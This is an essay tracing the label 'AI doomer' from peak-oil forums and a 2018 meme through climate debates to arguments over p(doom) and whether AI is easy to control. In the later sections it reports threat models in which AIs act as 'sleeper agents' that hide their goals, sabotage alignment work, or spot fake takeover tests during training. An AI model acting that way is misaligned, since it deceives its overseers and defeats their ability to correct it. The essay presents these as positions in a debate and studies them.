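# The label "AI doomer": where it came from, what it means and who accepts it

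## The word before AI: peak oil, climate and a 2018 drawing

An "AI doomer" is someone who thinks artificial intelligence may or probably will cause human extinction or a catastrophe of similar scale. Most people who use the term mean it as an insult, though some people called doomers have adopted it. People disagree about how likely someone must think the catastrophe is to count as a doomer.

Arguments about doomers often use a few other terms. A person's p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is their estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something about as bad. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Fatalism is the belief that nobody can prevent an outcome. A pessimist can think an outcome is likely without being a fatalist, like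 someone who believes a flood is 90% likely but spends the week filling sandbags.

In ordinary use, "doomer" blurs that last distinction. In its slang entry for the word, last updated in July 2025, Merriam-Webster lists AI and the climate as typical subjects of a doomer's pessimism and adds that doomers often believe "nothing can be done". Both the word and its sense of futility are older than the debate over AI.

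In early English, a doom was a law or a judgment, so a doomer could be a judge. By the 15th century, doom also meant destiny, usually an unhappy one. In the late 16th century, the playwright Robert Greene used "doomer of bad-boding fates" for Ate, the Greek goddess of ruin, in *Friar Bacon and Friar Bungay*. Doomer stayed rare until about 2005, when people worried about peak oil began using it.

### Peak oil

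Peak oil is the moment when world oil production reaches its maximum and begins to fall for good. In the early 2000s the idea had a large and anxious following online, and its critics already called such people "doomsters". Resilience's *The ‘Peak Oil’ cult* (2004), which attacked the movement in the month crude hit $50 a barrel, mocked the "global doomsters" who always think something is about to run out.

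In February 2005, a member of a peak-oil message board asked the others to name the board's best posters and, for fun, to rank each one's outlook. An optimist expected no effects, a moderate expected serious effects that people would survive, and a "doomer" thought it was all over for the human race. So the word began, in this sense, as a position on a scale, and the people doing the ranking mostly shared the underlying worry.

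Within weeks, members of the board were arguing about whether a doomer had to be someone who had given up. When one member called himself a doomer, another disagreed. The objector wrote that doomers "slink into their holes", and called him "a fighter, not a doomer" because he had written a book and hundreds of posts, which nobody would do if they thought all effort was futile.

Patrick White described what the doomers expected in Canada's Globe and Mail in March 2008, in an article that Resilience's *Peak oil* (2008) reprints at length. They expected oil production to peak within a year or so and then plunge. Fuel would become so expensive that tractors would stand idle, people would go hungry and homes would go cold. Financial markets would then collapse, and social order with them.

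Matt Savinar's website, Life After the Oil Crash, carried a popular version of the argument behind the scenario. A disillusioned reader who signed as "Doctor Doom" retold it in Peak Oil Debunked's *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006). In that retelling, output starts to decline long before the oil runs out, and the decline alone is enough to wreck an economy that depends on oil. Building wind farms, nuclear plants or electric cars also takes energy, which will be scarce by then, so it is already too late to switch. Modern farming runs on fossil fuels too, so billions of people starve or die in wars over what remains. Wiktionary's first definition of *doomer* is still a person who believes that oil depletion will "inevitably" bring a severe recession or depression and then a Malthusian catastrophe, in which there is too little food for the population.

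White reported that thousands of North Americans who believed this were storing food, planting gardens, learning to can vegetables and recycling their own manure. Some men had what they called "socially responsible vasectomies". Paul Chefurka, an Ottawa civil servant who had spent much of his life denying global warming, came across some peak-oil websites while reading about greenhouse gases and told White he was "a changed man" about 30 seconds later. He called himself a doomer but kept his distance from the "buy-canned-food-and-bullets crowd". By 2008 he had softened his first, fatalistic view and expected a long economic downturn instead of a sudden collapse. He had swapped a large suburban house for a bungalow in the city, bought a smaller car, cut back on flying, and started a garden that supplied a fifth of the food he and his partner ate in the warmer months. Chris Lisle, a US Army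 Ranger and another doomer in White's article, included keeping "a positive attitude" in his survival advice.

Chefurka later described, in *Approaching the Limits to Growth* (October 2012), five stages of awareness that people pass through as they take in the world's problems. At the last stage they give up on finding a solution as "a waste of effort", and depression becomes a danger. He saw two ways out. Some people worked on food and resilience in their own neighbourhoods, while others, including Chefurka, turned to self-knowledge and a personal spirituality. Both responses combine fatalism about the large outcome with a good deal of purposeful activity, and the word "doomer" has never described that combination well.

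Doctor Doom, a defector from the movement, had noticed something similar. The writer fell into "black despair" on reading Savinar's site and then found at least two types of doomer. The fatalists saw no point in doing anything, while the "powerdowners" wanted to wind industrial civilisation down to a simpler farming life and seemed to look forward to it. Both thought the end of modern life was inevitable. The blog existed solely to refute the movement, so the unflattering parts need some discounting, such as the accusations that powerdowners were Marxists and hoped to lead the new agrarian society. But the basic split fits with what White found two years later.

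Doctor Doom's essay gives several reasons for leaving. Doctor Doom thought Savinar's argument had four faults. It treated any drop below present consumption as a disaster, though people waste a great deal of energy. It assumed that work now done with oil could only ever be done with oil. It counted the energy needed to build efficient cars as additional energy use, though factories were already using about as much to build inefficient ones. And it dismissed each alternative because it couldn't replace oil alone, though several together might. Doctor Doom also argued that if doomers persuade enough people that collapse is unavoidable, people will stop looking for alternatives, and that may cause the collapse. This last objection concerns the belief's effect on those who hold it, so it would stand even if the doomers were right about the geology.

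Hemenway (2010) wrote in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism* that many in the peak-oil community "chafe at the label of doomer", but conceded that a lot of them, himself included, had an apocalyptic bent. After he suggested in an earlier article that the peak might bring mass unemployment and hardship but no collapse, hundreds of readers wrote to call him a naive optimist and a "cornucopian", the movement's word for someone who thinks resources will never run short. Doctor Doom, who thought oil production was already at or near its peak, reported the same treatment. Doomers called anyone who doubted that collapse was inevitable an "optimist", but Doctor Doom preferred "realist".

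Hemenway first supposed that gloomy people chose gloomy forecasts, but he ended up with a cultural explanation. He came to believe that Western societies have a very old story, found in Greek flood myths, the Book of Daniel and modern sects, in which a corrupt world perishes and a chosen few start again, and that people turn to it whenever times are uncertain. It is a good, careful essay, and Hemenway says outright that the doomers "may be right this time". Explaining why a belief appeals to people does not settle whether it is true. Other writers were less careful. On the day White's article came out, Derek Brower told Guardian readers that peak oil was a "doomsday cult". The year after, the Toronto Star's Cathal Kelly wrote of the "high priests of the doomer set", meaning Savinar and the author James Howard Kunstler. Bull (2009), in *Meet The Doomers*, passed Kelly's article on to readers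 of Raise the Hammer, a local website in Hamilton, Ontario, that took peak oil seriously. His introduction said, in effect, that anyone who thought "we" were nuts should look at these people. The label was already useful to people who had a milder version of the same worry and wanted to look sensible.

### The drawing

The doomer's face came later, from elsewhere on the internet. It is based on Wojak, a simple line drawing of a sad bald man. The drawing appeared on a Polish image board in 2009, and nobody knows who made it. A year later a user called "Wojak" posted it on a German board, apparently to lament not having a girlfriend. From there it spread to 4chan, a large English-language board where people post images anonymously. It became popular as "the Feels Guy", which people used to express shared sadness.

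Don Caldwell, editor in chief of the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, explained in MEL Magazine's *How Wojak Memes Took Over the Internet* why Wojak has lasted. Anyone can copy the outline, and readers know the shape of the head so well that they look straight for whatever has changed. A hat or a pair of glasses is enough to create a new type of person. In 2018, 4chan users began making many of these characters, with names that rhyme with "boomer", short for "baby boomer".

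MEL Magazine's *4chan’s ‘Doomer’ Memes Are a Strange Frontier in Online Extremism* describes the doomer and related meme characters. The "30-year-old boomer" is too young to be a real baby boomer but shares their outlook. He trades crypto, drinks Monster Energy, rides his lawnmower and trusts that things will keep improving. The zoomer, from Generation Z, likes Fortnite and coconut water. The men in their twenties are the cheerful bloomer, the vaguely artistic gloomer and the doomer.

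The first doomer was a drawing of a 23-year-old man. The caption described him as very depressed, an alcoholic with "no hope of career advancement" and at high risk of opioid addiction. In the standard version he smokes, has dark rings under his eyes, and wears a black woollen hat and a black hooded sweatshirt. He has almost no friends and has stopped looking for any. Know Your Meme traces the drawing to a post of 16 September 2018 on /biz/, 4chan's business and finance board, while Kaitlyn Tiffany wrote in The Atlantic in February 2020 that it first appeared on /r9k/, another 4chan board. According to Know Your Meme, the drawing reached /r9k/ the next day, which probably explains the discrepancy. Its account is the more precise of the two.

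The doomer meme was a joke, but the people who shared it also used it to talk about their own depression. MEL Magazine interpreted the other "-oomers" as fantasies about more bearable lives, and the doomer as the character 4chan's unhappy users recognised as themselves. His defining belief is that change isn't possible "and therefore nothing matters". The magazine found antisemitic tropes and talk of the West's collapse in some of the memes. Its writer, who admitted to being "a bit of a doomer" too, worried about where that much despair might lead.

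This young man has little in common with Paul Chefurka. The peak-oil doomer, like Doctor Doom, made a definite claim about the world, and critics could attack each step of the argument. The 2018 doomer is defined by his mood. He may believe that the world is ending, from climate change or anything else, but no particular forecast makes him a doomer, and disproving one would not improve his mood. After 2018, "doomer" could describe a person's forecast or his temperament, and a speaker could shift from the first meaning to the second while using the same word.

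A female counterpart, "doomer girl", appeared in January 2020, with black hair, a choker and sad eyes. According to Tiffany, many of the people who spread the meme were women taking the character from 4chan for themselves. Know Your Meme's *Doomer Girl* records both affectionate and mocking uses.

### Climate

Critics had been calling environmental pessimists doomers for some years before the 2018 drawing. As early as 2007, Richard Heinberg, a leading peak-oil writer, compared the peak-oil and climate debates. He said some peak-oil activists were "doomers" who saw no hope for modern civilisation, and some people likewise thought the climate had already passed a tipping point. By 2014 critics were using the word for the English writer Paul Kingsnorth, whose 2009 Dark Mountain manifesto attacked the idea of progress. The word reached a general audience in 2019, when the novelist Jonathan Franzen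 published "What If We Stopped Pretending?" in The New Yorker. Franzen argued that people could no longer avert climatic catastrophe and should stop acting as if they could. Commentators responded with the word "doomer", and Facebook groups with names like Near Term Human Extinction Support Group shared the essay approvingly.

Those groups had a more serious text in "Deep Adaptation", a paper that Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, had published himself. Bendell claimed there was no chance of averting a near-term breakdown of civilisation and that people should prepare to live through it. By March 2020 the paper had been downloaded more than half a million times, and the BBC that month described it as the closest thing self-described "climate doomers" had to a manifesto.

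The climate scientist Michael Mann called Bendell's paper "pseudo-scientific nonsense" and a "dangerous new strain of crypto-denialism" that would lead to "the very same path of inaction" as outright denial of climate change. He was making two accusations, which need different answers. One is that Bendell got the science wrong, which Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt argued in detail for openDemocracy in July 2020. The other is Doctor Doom's old complaint that, whatever the science, people who think the fight is lost will stop fighting, which would suit the oil companies. Bendell did want people to act, but by adapting to a breakdown he thought they could not stop. Mann considered that inaction because he wanted to stop the breakdown.

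Mann's second charge is a claim about psychology, and it fits some doomers better than others. Genevieve Guenther, a climate writer whom Merriam-Webster quotes from a Guardian interview of June 2025, sorts doomers by the source of their despair. Some have misread the science and believe that collapse within 20 or 30 years is certain whatever anyone does, which Guenther says is untrue. Others are nihilists who pride themselves on being the only ones able to face the truth, and she has only disdain for them. A third group has watched powerful people do nothing for years and has lost faith in politics. Guenther thinks this last kind of despair is the most reasonable, and she responds to it by admitting that the situation is frightening and then asking people to phone their elected officials. Calling people in this group deniers in disguise seems unlikely to persuade them to do so.

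### What the word brought with it

By the time people began to say "doomer" about AI, the word had already been used as a put-down. It suggested low spirits, perhaps a hooded young man with a cigarette. It also suggested giving up and, after Mann, could imply that giving up helps the other side. It was slightly funny too, which makes it hard to answer without sounding humourless. These associations don't depend on how likely the person called a doomer thinks a catastrophe is, or on what they are doing about it.

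Merriam-Webster's definition emphasizes futility, which fits poorly with one of the quotations in its own entry. The quotation, from Benj Edwards of Ars Technica in January 2025, concerns a California bill to regulate AI and the prominent backers whom critics "labeled as 'AI doomers'". People who campaign for a law presumably think it could make a difference.

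## How the word reached AI, and what people meant by it

Bleak forecasts about AI were circulating before people called the forecasters doomers. The best-known forecaster was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In September 2021 he took questions from anonymous guests in an online chat, and MIRI published the transcript that November. When one guest asked how he would assign researchers if he were dictator, Yudkowsky said he didn't know. The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could hope for a "miracle", meaning that some part of his picture of the world was wrong, and prepare to take advantage of it. He called this "trying to die with more dignity".

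His reasons were mostly technical. He thought a careful company might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever a human mind can, and hold it back. But he expected others to catch up within months or a couple of years, and nobody knew how to align a system powerful enough to stop them.

The transcript opens with a warning that its gloom could be self-fulfilling, because people who think AI developers will never cooperate won't try to make them. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had reminded Yudkowsky of this. Critics had already said the same of peak-oil and climate doomers. Yudkowsky accepted the point and added that some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic, two AI companies, would probably rather cooperate than destroy the world, and that even a year's delay was worth having.

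On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky developed the idea in a post on LessWrong, a forum he had founded where people argue about AI and how to reason well. The post announced that MIRI had a new "Death With Dignity" strategy, and began by calling it obvious that humanity would not solve alignment "or even go out with much of a fight". Given the date, readers could not be sure how seriously to take it. A later comment, which Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares endorsed, explained that the joke was limited to the title and one of the answers.

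The post contains a rule for deciding what to work on, although it reads like a surrender. Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds adds one "bit" of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, and so does raising it from 0.1% to 0.2%, so someone who thinks humanity is nearly certain to die still has something to work for. When an imaginary questioner asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle, Yudkowsky answers, "Don't be ridiculous." He admitted, though, that he was trying a little less hard than before.

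*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, granted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that raising the log odds was the right aim. It objected that the mood sounded "demotivating and depressing" and so seemed a poor way to raise them. The title borrows from card games, where a losing player's "outs" are the few cards that could still win. The phrase "ineffective doomerism", also from the replies to Yudkowsky, is the earliest use of the word about AI found so far, though older ones may well exist.

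### Two uses from the spring of 2023

In March 2023 Scott Alexander published *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, without defining "doomer". He listed estimates, from people who took the danger seriously, of the chance that AI would kill everyone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano 10–20%, and the average person working on alignment about 30%. Yudkowsky seemed to be above 90%, and Alexander put his own estimate at around 33%. He apologised for making Yudkowsky look like the only person above 50%, and said he couldn't think of "other doomers" who were famous and had given a number. He seems to have reserved the word for people who thought catastrophe more likely than not.

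Alexander also had a theory about why he and the doomers disagreed. Both sides imagined a future AI clever enough to invent a weapon that kills everyone. Alexander expected that people would first have AIs as clever as the greatest human scientists, and cooperative enough to help solve alignment in time. The doomers he talked to thought these AIs might be "sleeper agents" that hid their real goals and handed over solutions designed to fail. The two sides also disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve and how single-mindedly it would pursue a goal. Used this way, "doomer" refers to a view about how AI will develop, which leads to a high estimate of the risk.

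A month later the word had a much rougher meaning in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems. Yudkowsky had replied in Time that the letter did not go far enough and that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, asked whether he counted as a doomer. He doubted that robots would take over the world but worried that a flood of convincing misinformation would undermine democracy.

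Weiss-Blatt answered with a checklist of seven criteria, all of which a person had to meet to count as a doomer. By her first six criteria, doomers make up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, have no evidence for them, have seen or read too much science fiction, want AI stopped, believe that only they and a chosen few can stop it, and expect frightened people to support them with money. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, supplied the seventh, that doomers ignore what their proposals would cost. Weiss-Blatt decided that Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology met all seven and that Marcus didn't.

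The checklist doesn't include a probability. Nobody could sincerely accept the label under it, because they would have to agree that they had made up their scenarios. Thierer's item is the most useful, since anyone can check whether a person who wants to stop AI has considered the downsides of stopping it. Weiss-Blatt did not stick to the list herself. Her first example was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was building AI as fast as he could and whose frightening remarks she explained as marketing. She also quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who compared "AI doomism" to an apocalyptic religion, much as a Guardian writer had called peak oil a doomsday cult 15 years earlier.

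### The case against saying "doomer"

People who worried about AI were by now using the word among themselves, and a member of LessWrong wrote a post giving reasons not to. The main one came from the essayist Paul Graham, who thinks people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity. Someone who believes, on the evidence they have, that AI will probably kill us can drop that belief when the evidence changes. That is harder for someone who calls themselves a doomer, because the word describes a kind of person. It is also easier to dismiss a person than an argument. Doomers and non-doomers end up with separate groups of friends, and anyone who changes their mind becomes the odd one out. The writer admitted adding to this pressure by acting surprised when somebody gave an unexpected p(doom).

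This is plausible, though it rests on Graham's observation and the writer's own experience, and it would apply to any short name that caught on. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI invoked the same principle, "keep your identity small", and said it should drop any "stereotypical" MIRI belief that turned out to be wrong.

The writer also complained that outsiders had chosen the word, often as an insult, and that it sounded like "boomer". In most areas of life, people would consider it hostile to give a group a name that most of its members had not adopted. The writer conceded that groups sometimes take over an insult and neutralise it, as the rationalists who gather on LessWrong may have done with "rats", but thought that a neutral label could still turn a belief into an identity.

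The writer had also assumed that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) of about 80% or more, then asked a few people at a party what they thought it meant. Some agreed. Others thought it meant anyone who considered AI a serious worry, even if they put p(doom) at only 5%. Others meant a particular set of researchers around MIRI, such as Yudkowsky, Soares and Evan Hubinger. The writer therefore suggested saying "people who assign 80+% to Doom", or whatever one actually meant. That takes longer to say, but the writer thought that making it slightly harder to talk about people might encourage everyone to talk about ideas. Anyone who needed a short term could say "AI pessimist" or "AI concerned".

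Several members disagreed. One reported that people at Constellation, a Berkeley workspace for AI safety researchers, and at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field, commonly used "doomer" to refer to "a real cluster of views", without meaning it as an insult. Another member, who had mainly seen the word used as a taunt on Twitter, was fascinated to hear this. Both were probably right about the places they knew, so someone who picks up the word in a Berkeley office could insult people unintentionally by using it online.

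Someone else described the cluster as a high p(doom) and the beliefs that AI will have little effect on the world before it becomes very dangerous and that powerful AIs will be highly rational agents. "AI pessimist" covers only the first. The member suggested "MIRI-style pessimist", and the post's author liked it. This is close to the divide Alexander had described, and it is the best defence of having some special word, though it doesn't show that the word has to be "doomer".

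"AI pessimist" is also too broad, because it would group together people who agree on little except that AI is bad news. One member pointed out that the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru are very pessimistic about AI but are also fierce critics of the extinction argument. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, whose writer belongs to a similar group, the "Skeptics", separates them from the "Doomers". Skeptics object to the harm AI is doing to people now, including disinformation, faulty facial recognition and fake sexual images.

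### A movement without a name

In the bluntest reply, one critic wrote that people were spending tens of millions of dollars a year to promote "a very significant political program", and that everyone else needed a name for it. The critic would have gladly used "AI safety", but had heard that the term now referred to other people with other aims, and so chose a rude name over an inaccurate one.

The preferred name for the field had been changing. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an account by a researcher in the field, quotes the author's 2021 doctoral thesis, which said that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual name for technical work on existential risk, and that "AI alignment" was now more popular and more specific. Another researcher later told the author that they did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". The author thought the same person might have said the opposite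 five years earlier.

Yudkowsky had given up on the term "AI safety" because he thought it had come to mean fundable, relatable topics that had little to do with extinction. He and others promoted the deliberately ugly name "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead. A company that has taught a chatbot not to swear can say it works on safety, but it would have trouble claiming that this stops AI from killing everyone. In May 2023, Worley (2023) titled a piece *AI Notkilleveryoneism* and was pleased that the pause letter and Yudkowsky's response had made the danger easier to discuss.

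The name's clumsiness protected it but also kept people from using it. The critic who preferred rudeness called it unsuitable and noted that few people had adopted it. The name also contains a strong claim. One LessWrong member advised people not to say "kill literally everyone" unless they were confident that a misaligned AI would do that, since an AI could take over and leave some people alive. Another problem is that the word names a kind of work, and there is no convenient word for the people who do it.

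The critic was right that a political programme needs a name, but the people called doomers may not share one programme. When Landau Taylor later assessed what they had achieved in *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a LessWrong reader complained that he treated them as one "AI doomer movement". Some of them want to stop building advanced AI, and others work at the companies that build it.

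### Three senses and four bands

AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, a page by specialists and volunteers who answer common questions about AI risk, separates three views that might earn someone the label:

- AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to justify making sacrifices to prevent it. Many AI researchers think this, as do the heads of some AI companies.
- Extinction is highly probable, but still worth trying to prevent. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI think this.
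- Extinction is inevitable, so there is no point in trying to prevent it.

"Climate doomer" often means a fatalist, but according to AISafety.info, fatalism is uncommon among people worried about AI. That seems right about campaigners and researchers, but fatalists may be easier to find elsewhere. A member of the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, once listed the positions they had heard over about ten years of conversations. One was that AGI will matter enormously, but that it is too late for anyone to influence how it turns out. The writer had heard this from effective altruists who did not focus on the long-term future and had presumably gone to work on something else.

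Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, tried to avoid the ambiguity by naming each range of p(doom). Someone below 2% is an "AGI risk fractionalist", someone from about 2% to 20% is "AGI-wary", from about 20% to 80% "AGI-alarmed", and above 80% "AGI-grim". He suggested separate terms, including "AGI variabilist" and "AGI eventualist", for people's preferences about whether and when to build AGI. AISafety.info notes that "doomer" tends to conflate the forecast with the policy.

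The names have not caught on, but the bands make some people's self-descriptions easier to compare. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for her p(doom), she replied that she was an optimist. According to AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*, the interviewer asked if that meant zero, and she said, "no, no, more like 15%". Bensinger would call her AGI-wary, and her figure was higher than those given by some people whom critics call doomers.

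*Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, a post, divides experts into "doomers", "worriers" and "dismissers". Its doomers think catastrophe is almost certain, often putting the probability above 95%. Its worriers' estimates range from below 0.1% to above 90%, so a person at 90% might belong to either camp. The two camps differ mainly in how confident they are in one theory, that intelligence has a "secret sauce" and that an AI which acquires it will very quickly become far more capable than humans.

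### A person at 10%

A person who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction is a doomer under some people's definitions but not others'.

| Definition | Is a person with a p(doom) of 10% a doomer? |
|---|---|
| AISafety.info: extinction is plausible enough to act on | Yes, if they think it worth making sacrifices to prevent |
| AISafety.info: extinction is highly probable | No |
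| AISafety.info: extinction is inevitable | No |
| Bensinger's bands | He would say "AGI-wary" |
| LessWrong party: 80% or more | No |
| LessWrong party: seriously worried, even at 5% | Yes, if they are worried |
| LessWrong party: the researchers around MIRI | Probably not, since most of them give far higher figures |
| Astral Codex Ten: apparently more than 50% | No |
| *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* | No, a "worrier" |
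| Techdirt: all seven criteria | The number makes no difference |

We can't infer from any of these answers whether the person wants a halt to AI development. Two people could both say 10% and still disagree about a halt. One might think an international halt would cut the risk to 2% and that the benefits of AI can wait. The other might think a halt would push the work into secret military projects, raise the risk to 12% and delay new medicines. To choose a policy, they need to know how much it would change the risk and what benefits it would delay or prevent, which they can't get from p(doom).

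A p(doom) may also include the chance that governments halt AI development. Suppose a third person thinks the risk is 1% if governments stop development in time and 37% if they don't, and sees a 75% chance that they will. Three-quarters of 1% plus a quarter of 37% is 10%, the same p(doom) as the other two people have. But the number is that low only because this person expects a halt, and he or she would be horrified if governments took it as a reason to carry on.

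People also leave out what period their number covers, or whether it assumes that someone builds AGI. Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement for developing technology as fast as possible, often dismiss any p(doom) as made up. That is one reason *Stop talking about p(doom)* calls the figure an extremely ineffective way to persuade anyone.

A very high p(doom) doesn't determine which policy someone supports either. In the 2021 chat, a guest asked Yudkowsky about stirring up public fear to slow AI research. He doubted it would help. He thought it might gain three months or two years but lose a lot of goodwill, and that governments might conclude they had to build AGI first. By 2023 he was arguing in Time for a shutdown. MIRI (2024) announced that it had become even more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments could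 agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. Its new top priority was to persuade the public and change policy.

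## Two attempts to name another side: AI Optimism and d/acc

People who disagreed with the doomers in 2023 also had trouble naming their side. The loudest of them belonged to e/acc, whose supporters called anyone who wanted to slow AI down a "doomer" or a "decel", short for decelerationist. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who shared much of their outlook, wrote in June 2023 that AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers were "paid to be doomers". That October he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which called for new enthusiasm about technology and markets and attacked people he believed feared progress and wanted to keep the world as it was.

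Many people fitted neither side. In November 2023 two AI researchers, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, launched a website called AI Optimism to argue that AI would be easy to control. The same month Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" as a name for people who loved technology but feared some of it.

### "AI is easy to control"

Pope and Belrose's main essay, "AI is easy to control", compares training an AI with bringing up a child. Parents can't adjust a child's brain directly, so they set an example and use rewards and punishments. Pope and Belrose called these "black box" methods and thought they worked strikingly well, since most people turn out reasonably decent, even though children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told just to be rebellious.

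AI developers have better tools. The behaviour of a neural network, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, depends on billions of numbers called weights, all of which its developers can read and change. They train it by gradient descent, in which software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's score on some task, adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Pope and Belrose called this a "white box" method.

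If a network were secretly planning to kill its users, the plan would take up some of its machinery, and Pope and Belrose expected gradient descent to dismantle that machinery and reuse it for something that raises the training score. Developers also control everything the network sees. They can put it in a simulated world, watch what it does, reset its memory and run the same test again, which no psychologist can do with a person. On this view, human values are easy for a network to learn, so an AI would become aligned before it was capable enough to destroy civilisation. Each generation of controllable AIs could then help control the next.

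They put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering". In Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope, then a doctoral student, estimated the chance of "pure AI doom" at less than 1%. He said many arguments made before any AI worth discussing existed had "turned out to be totally wrong".

Steven Byrnes, who studies how human drives such as compassion work and what they might mean for AI, wrote one of the longer replies, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He was much more pessimistic than Pope and Belrose, but he was glad to have an argument to answer after months of what he called "ad hominem vibes-based drivel" from both sides.

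Byrnes's first objection is that even if there is an easy way to control AI, some people won't use it. Some may want to win a war or get rich, and decide that the best way is to build an AI that pursues the same goal just as hard as they do. Others may think it wrong to make minds that exist only to serve. A few think AI is the next step in evolution and don't mind if humanity goes extinct, and others will just want to see what happens. Byrnes therefore expected a world with some well-supervised AIs and some ruthless, uncontrolled ones. Whether people survive that depends on regulation and on whether attacking is easier than defending. He thought reasonable people could disagree about the odds, but that nobody who considered the question carefully could put the risk as low as 1%.

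He also doubted the comparison with children. He thought people are mostly kind because evolution gave them the drives for it, and that parents deserve almost no credit for this. In his view, nobody can copy those drives into an AI because we don't know how they work.

Byrnes's other main objection was that the essay assumed future AI would be trained much as chatbots were in 2023. He expected something closer to a brain, which keeps changing its own connections as it thinks. Developers might test such an AI thoroughly, only for it to become a somewhat different AI by the following week. People were already trying to build AI like this, and he worried that they would take the essay as assurance that it was safe. For future AI that resembled chatbots, he found many of the optimistic arguments plausible, and many of the pessimistic ones too.

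Belrose, speaking only for herself, denied that the arguments depended on chatbots. She said they apply whenever developers adjust the network directly instead of relying on incentives or instructions, and that if an AI keeps learning after its release, developers can let it keep learning during tests too. She accepted that this kind of learning is less stable, but pointed out that instability also makes an AI less capable, so the pessimists needed a reason to think it would harm alignment more than capability. That is a good answer to the worry about brain-like AI, but it doesn't address competition, because a rival can still be careless however good one company's tools are.

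Nate Soares of MIRI admitted that he had only skimmed the essay before writing *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, and said he was "unimpressed". He saw a "huge gap" between having a network's weights and understanding what it is doing. Byrnes had similarly argued that if an aeroplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can soon explain why, but explaining why a chatbot wrote "apple" and not "banana" might take decades. Soares agreed that researchers would probably understand these networks eventually, but he expected them to learn how to make the networks more powerful first, and somebody to do so before anyone had learned how to align them.

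Pope replied that Soares had "completely misunderstood" the essay. He said "white box" referred to gradient descent, which works even when the person using it doesn't understand the network's inner workings. He was right about what the term meant, but the misreading shows that it was a poor choice, and Byrnes had begged everyone to stop using it. Pope was equally impatient with Soares's comparison between AI training and evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced a species that invented birth control. He thought the two processes were too different for one to tell us anything about the other.

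Soares had another argument, which the correction doesn't affect. At some point an AI will be able to overpower people for the first time. Researchers will have a theory about how it will behave then, but first theories often fail in untested conditions, as Newton's mechanics did at very high energies. Scientists normally learn from such a failure and try again, but they might not survive this one. Gradient descent can correct what a network does in training, but training can't include a genuine opportunity to take over the world, and Soares expected a clever AI to recognise a fake one. Pope and Belrose's best response is that a plot takes up some of the network's capacity even when the AI isn't acting on it, so training would remove it. Byrnes noted that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it, though Belrose saw no reason to expect brains to overwrite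 it.

There is now some evidence on how far good behaviour carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut Claude's own misbehaviour almost to zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test raised the test score but didn't improve the results of separate audits. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed it only in narrow contexts. So Pope and Belrose were right that developers can change a network's behaviour a great deal, but an estimate of 1% also requires the change to last in situations nobody has tested, which developers can't yet count on.

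### Who is an optimist?

Some readers liked the arguments but wished that Pope and Belrose had chosen another name. When Belrose mentioned "the others in the Optimist community" under Soares's post, a commenter asked her not to invent new tribes. The commenter wrote that most people who had thought hard about advanced AI did not consider themselves members of an optimist or a pessimist community. Talk of such communities, the commenter argued, was a "false description of the world" that might become true by dividing friends.

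Another commenter had also criticised the name but thought this was "playing dumb". In that commenter's view, the effective altruist and rationalist communities were already pessimistic, whatever they called themselves, and Pope and Belrose were reacting to that.

The critic disagreed and gave examples of people in those circles who were not pessimists, including Scott Alexander, whose p(doom) was around 33%. A one-in-three chance of doom seems hopeful only in an unusually pessimistic group, so the example tends to support the view the critic was disputing. It also shows how imprecise the word "optimist" is, since Lina Khan called herself one at 15%, and Pope and Belrose had built a website under that name to defend a figure of 1%.

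A third commenter distinguished optimists who think doom is unlikely from those who are hopeful by temperament. People admire hopefulness, so calling a low estimate of the risk "optimism" makes it sound like good character, when the estimate ought to depend on the evidence. "Doomer" has the same double meaning, and it makes a high estimate sound like a personal failing.

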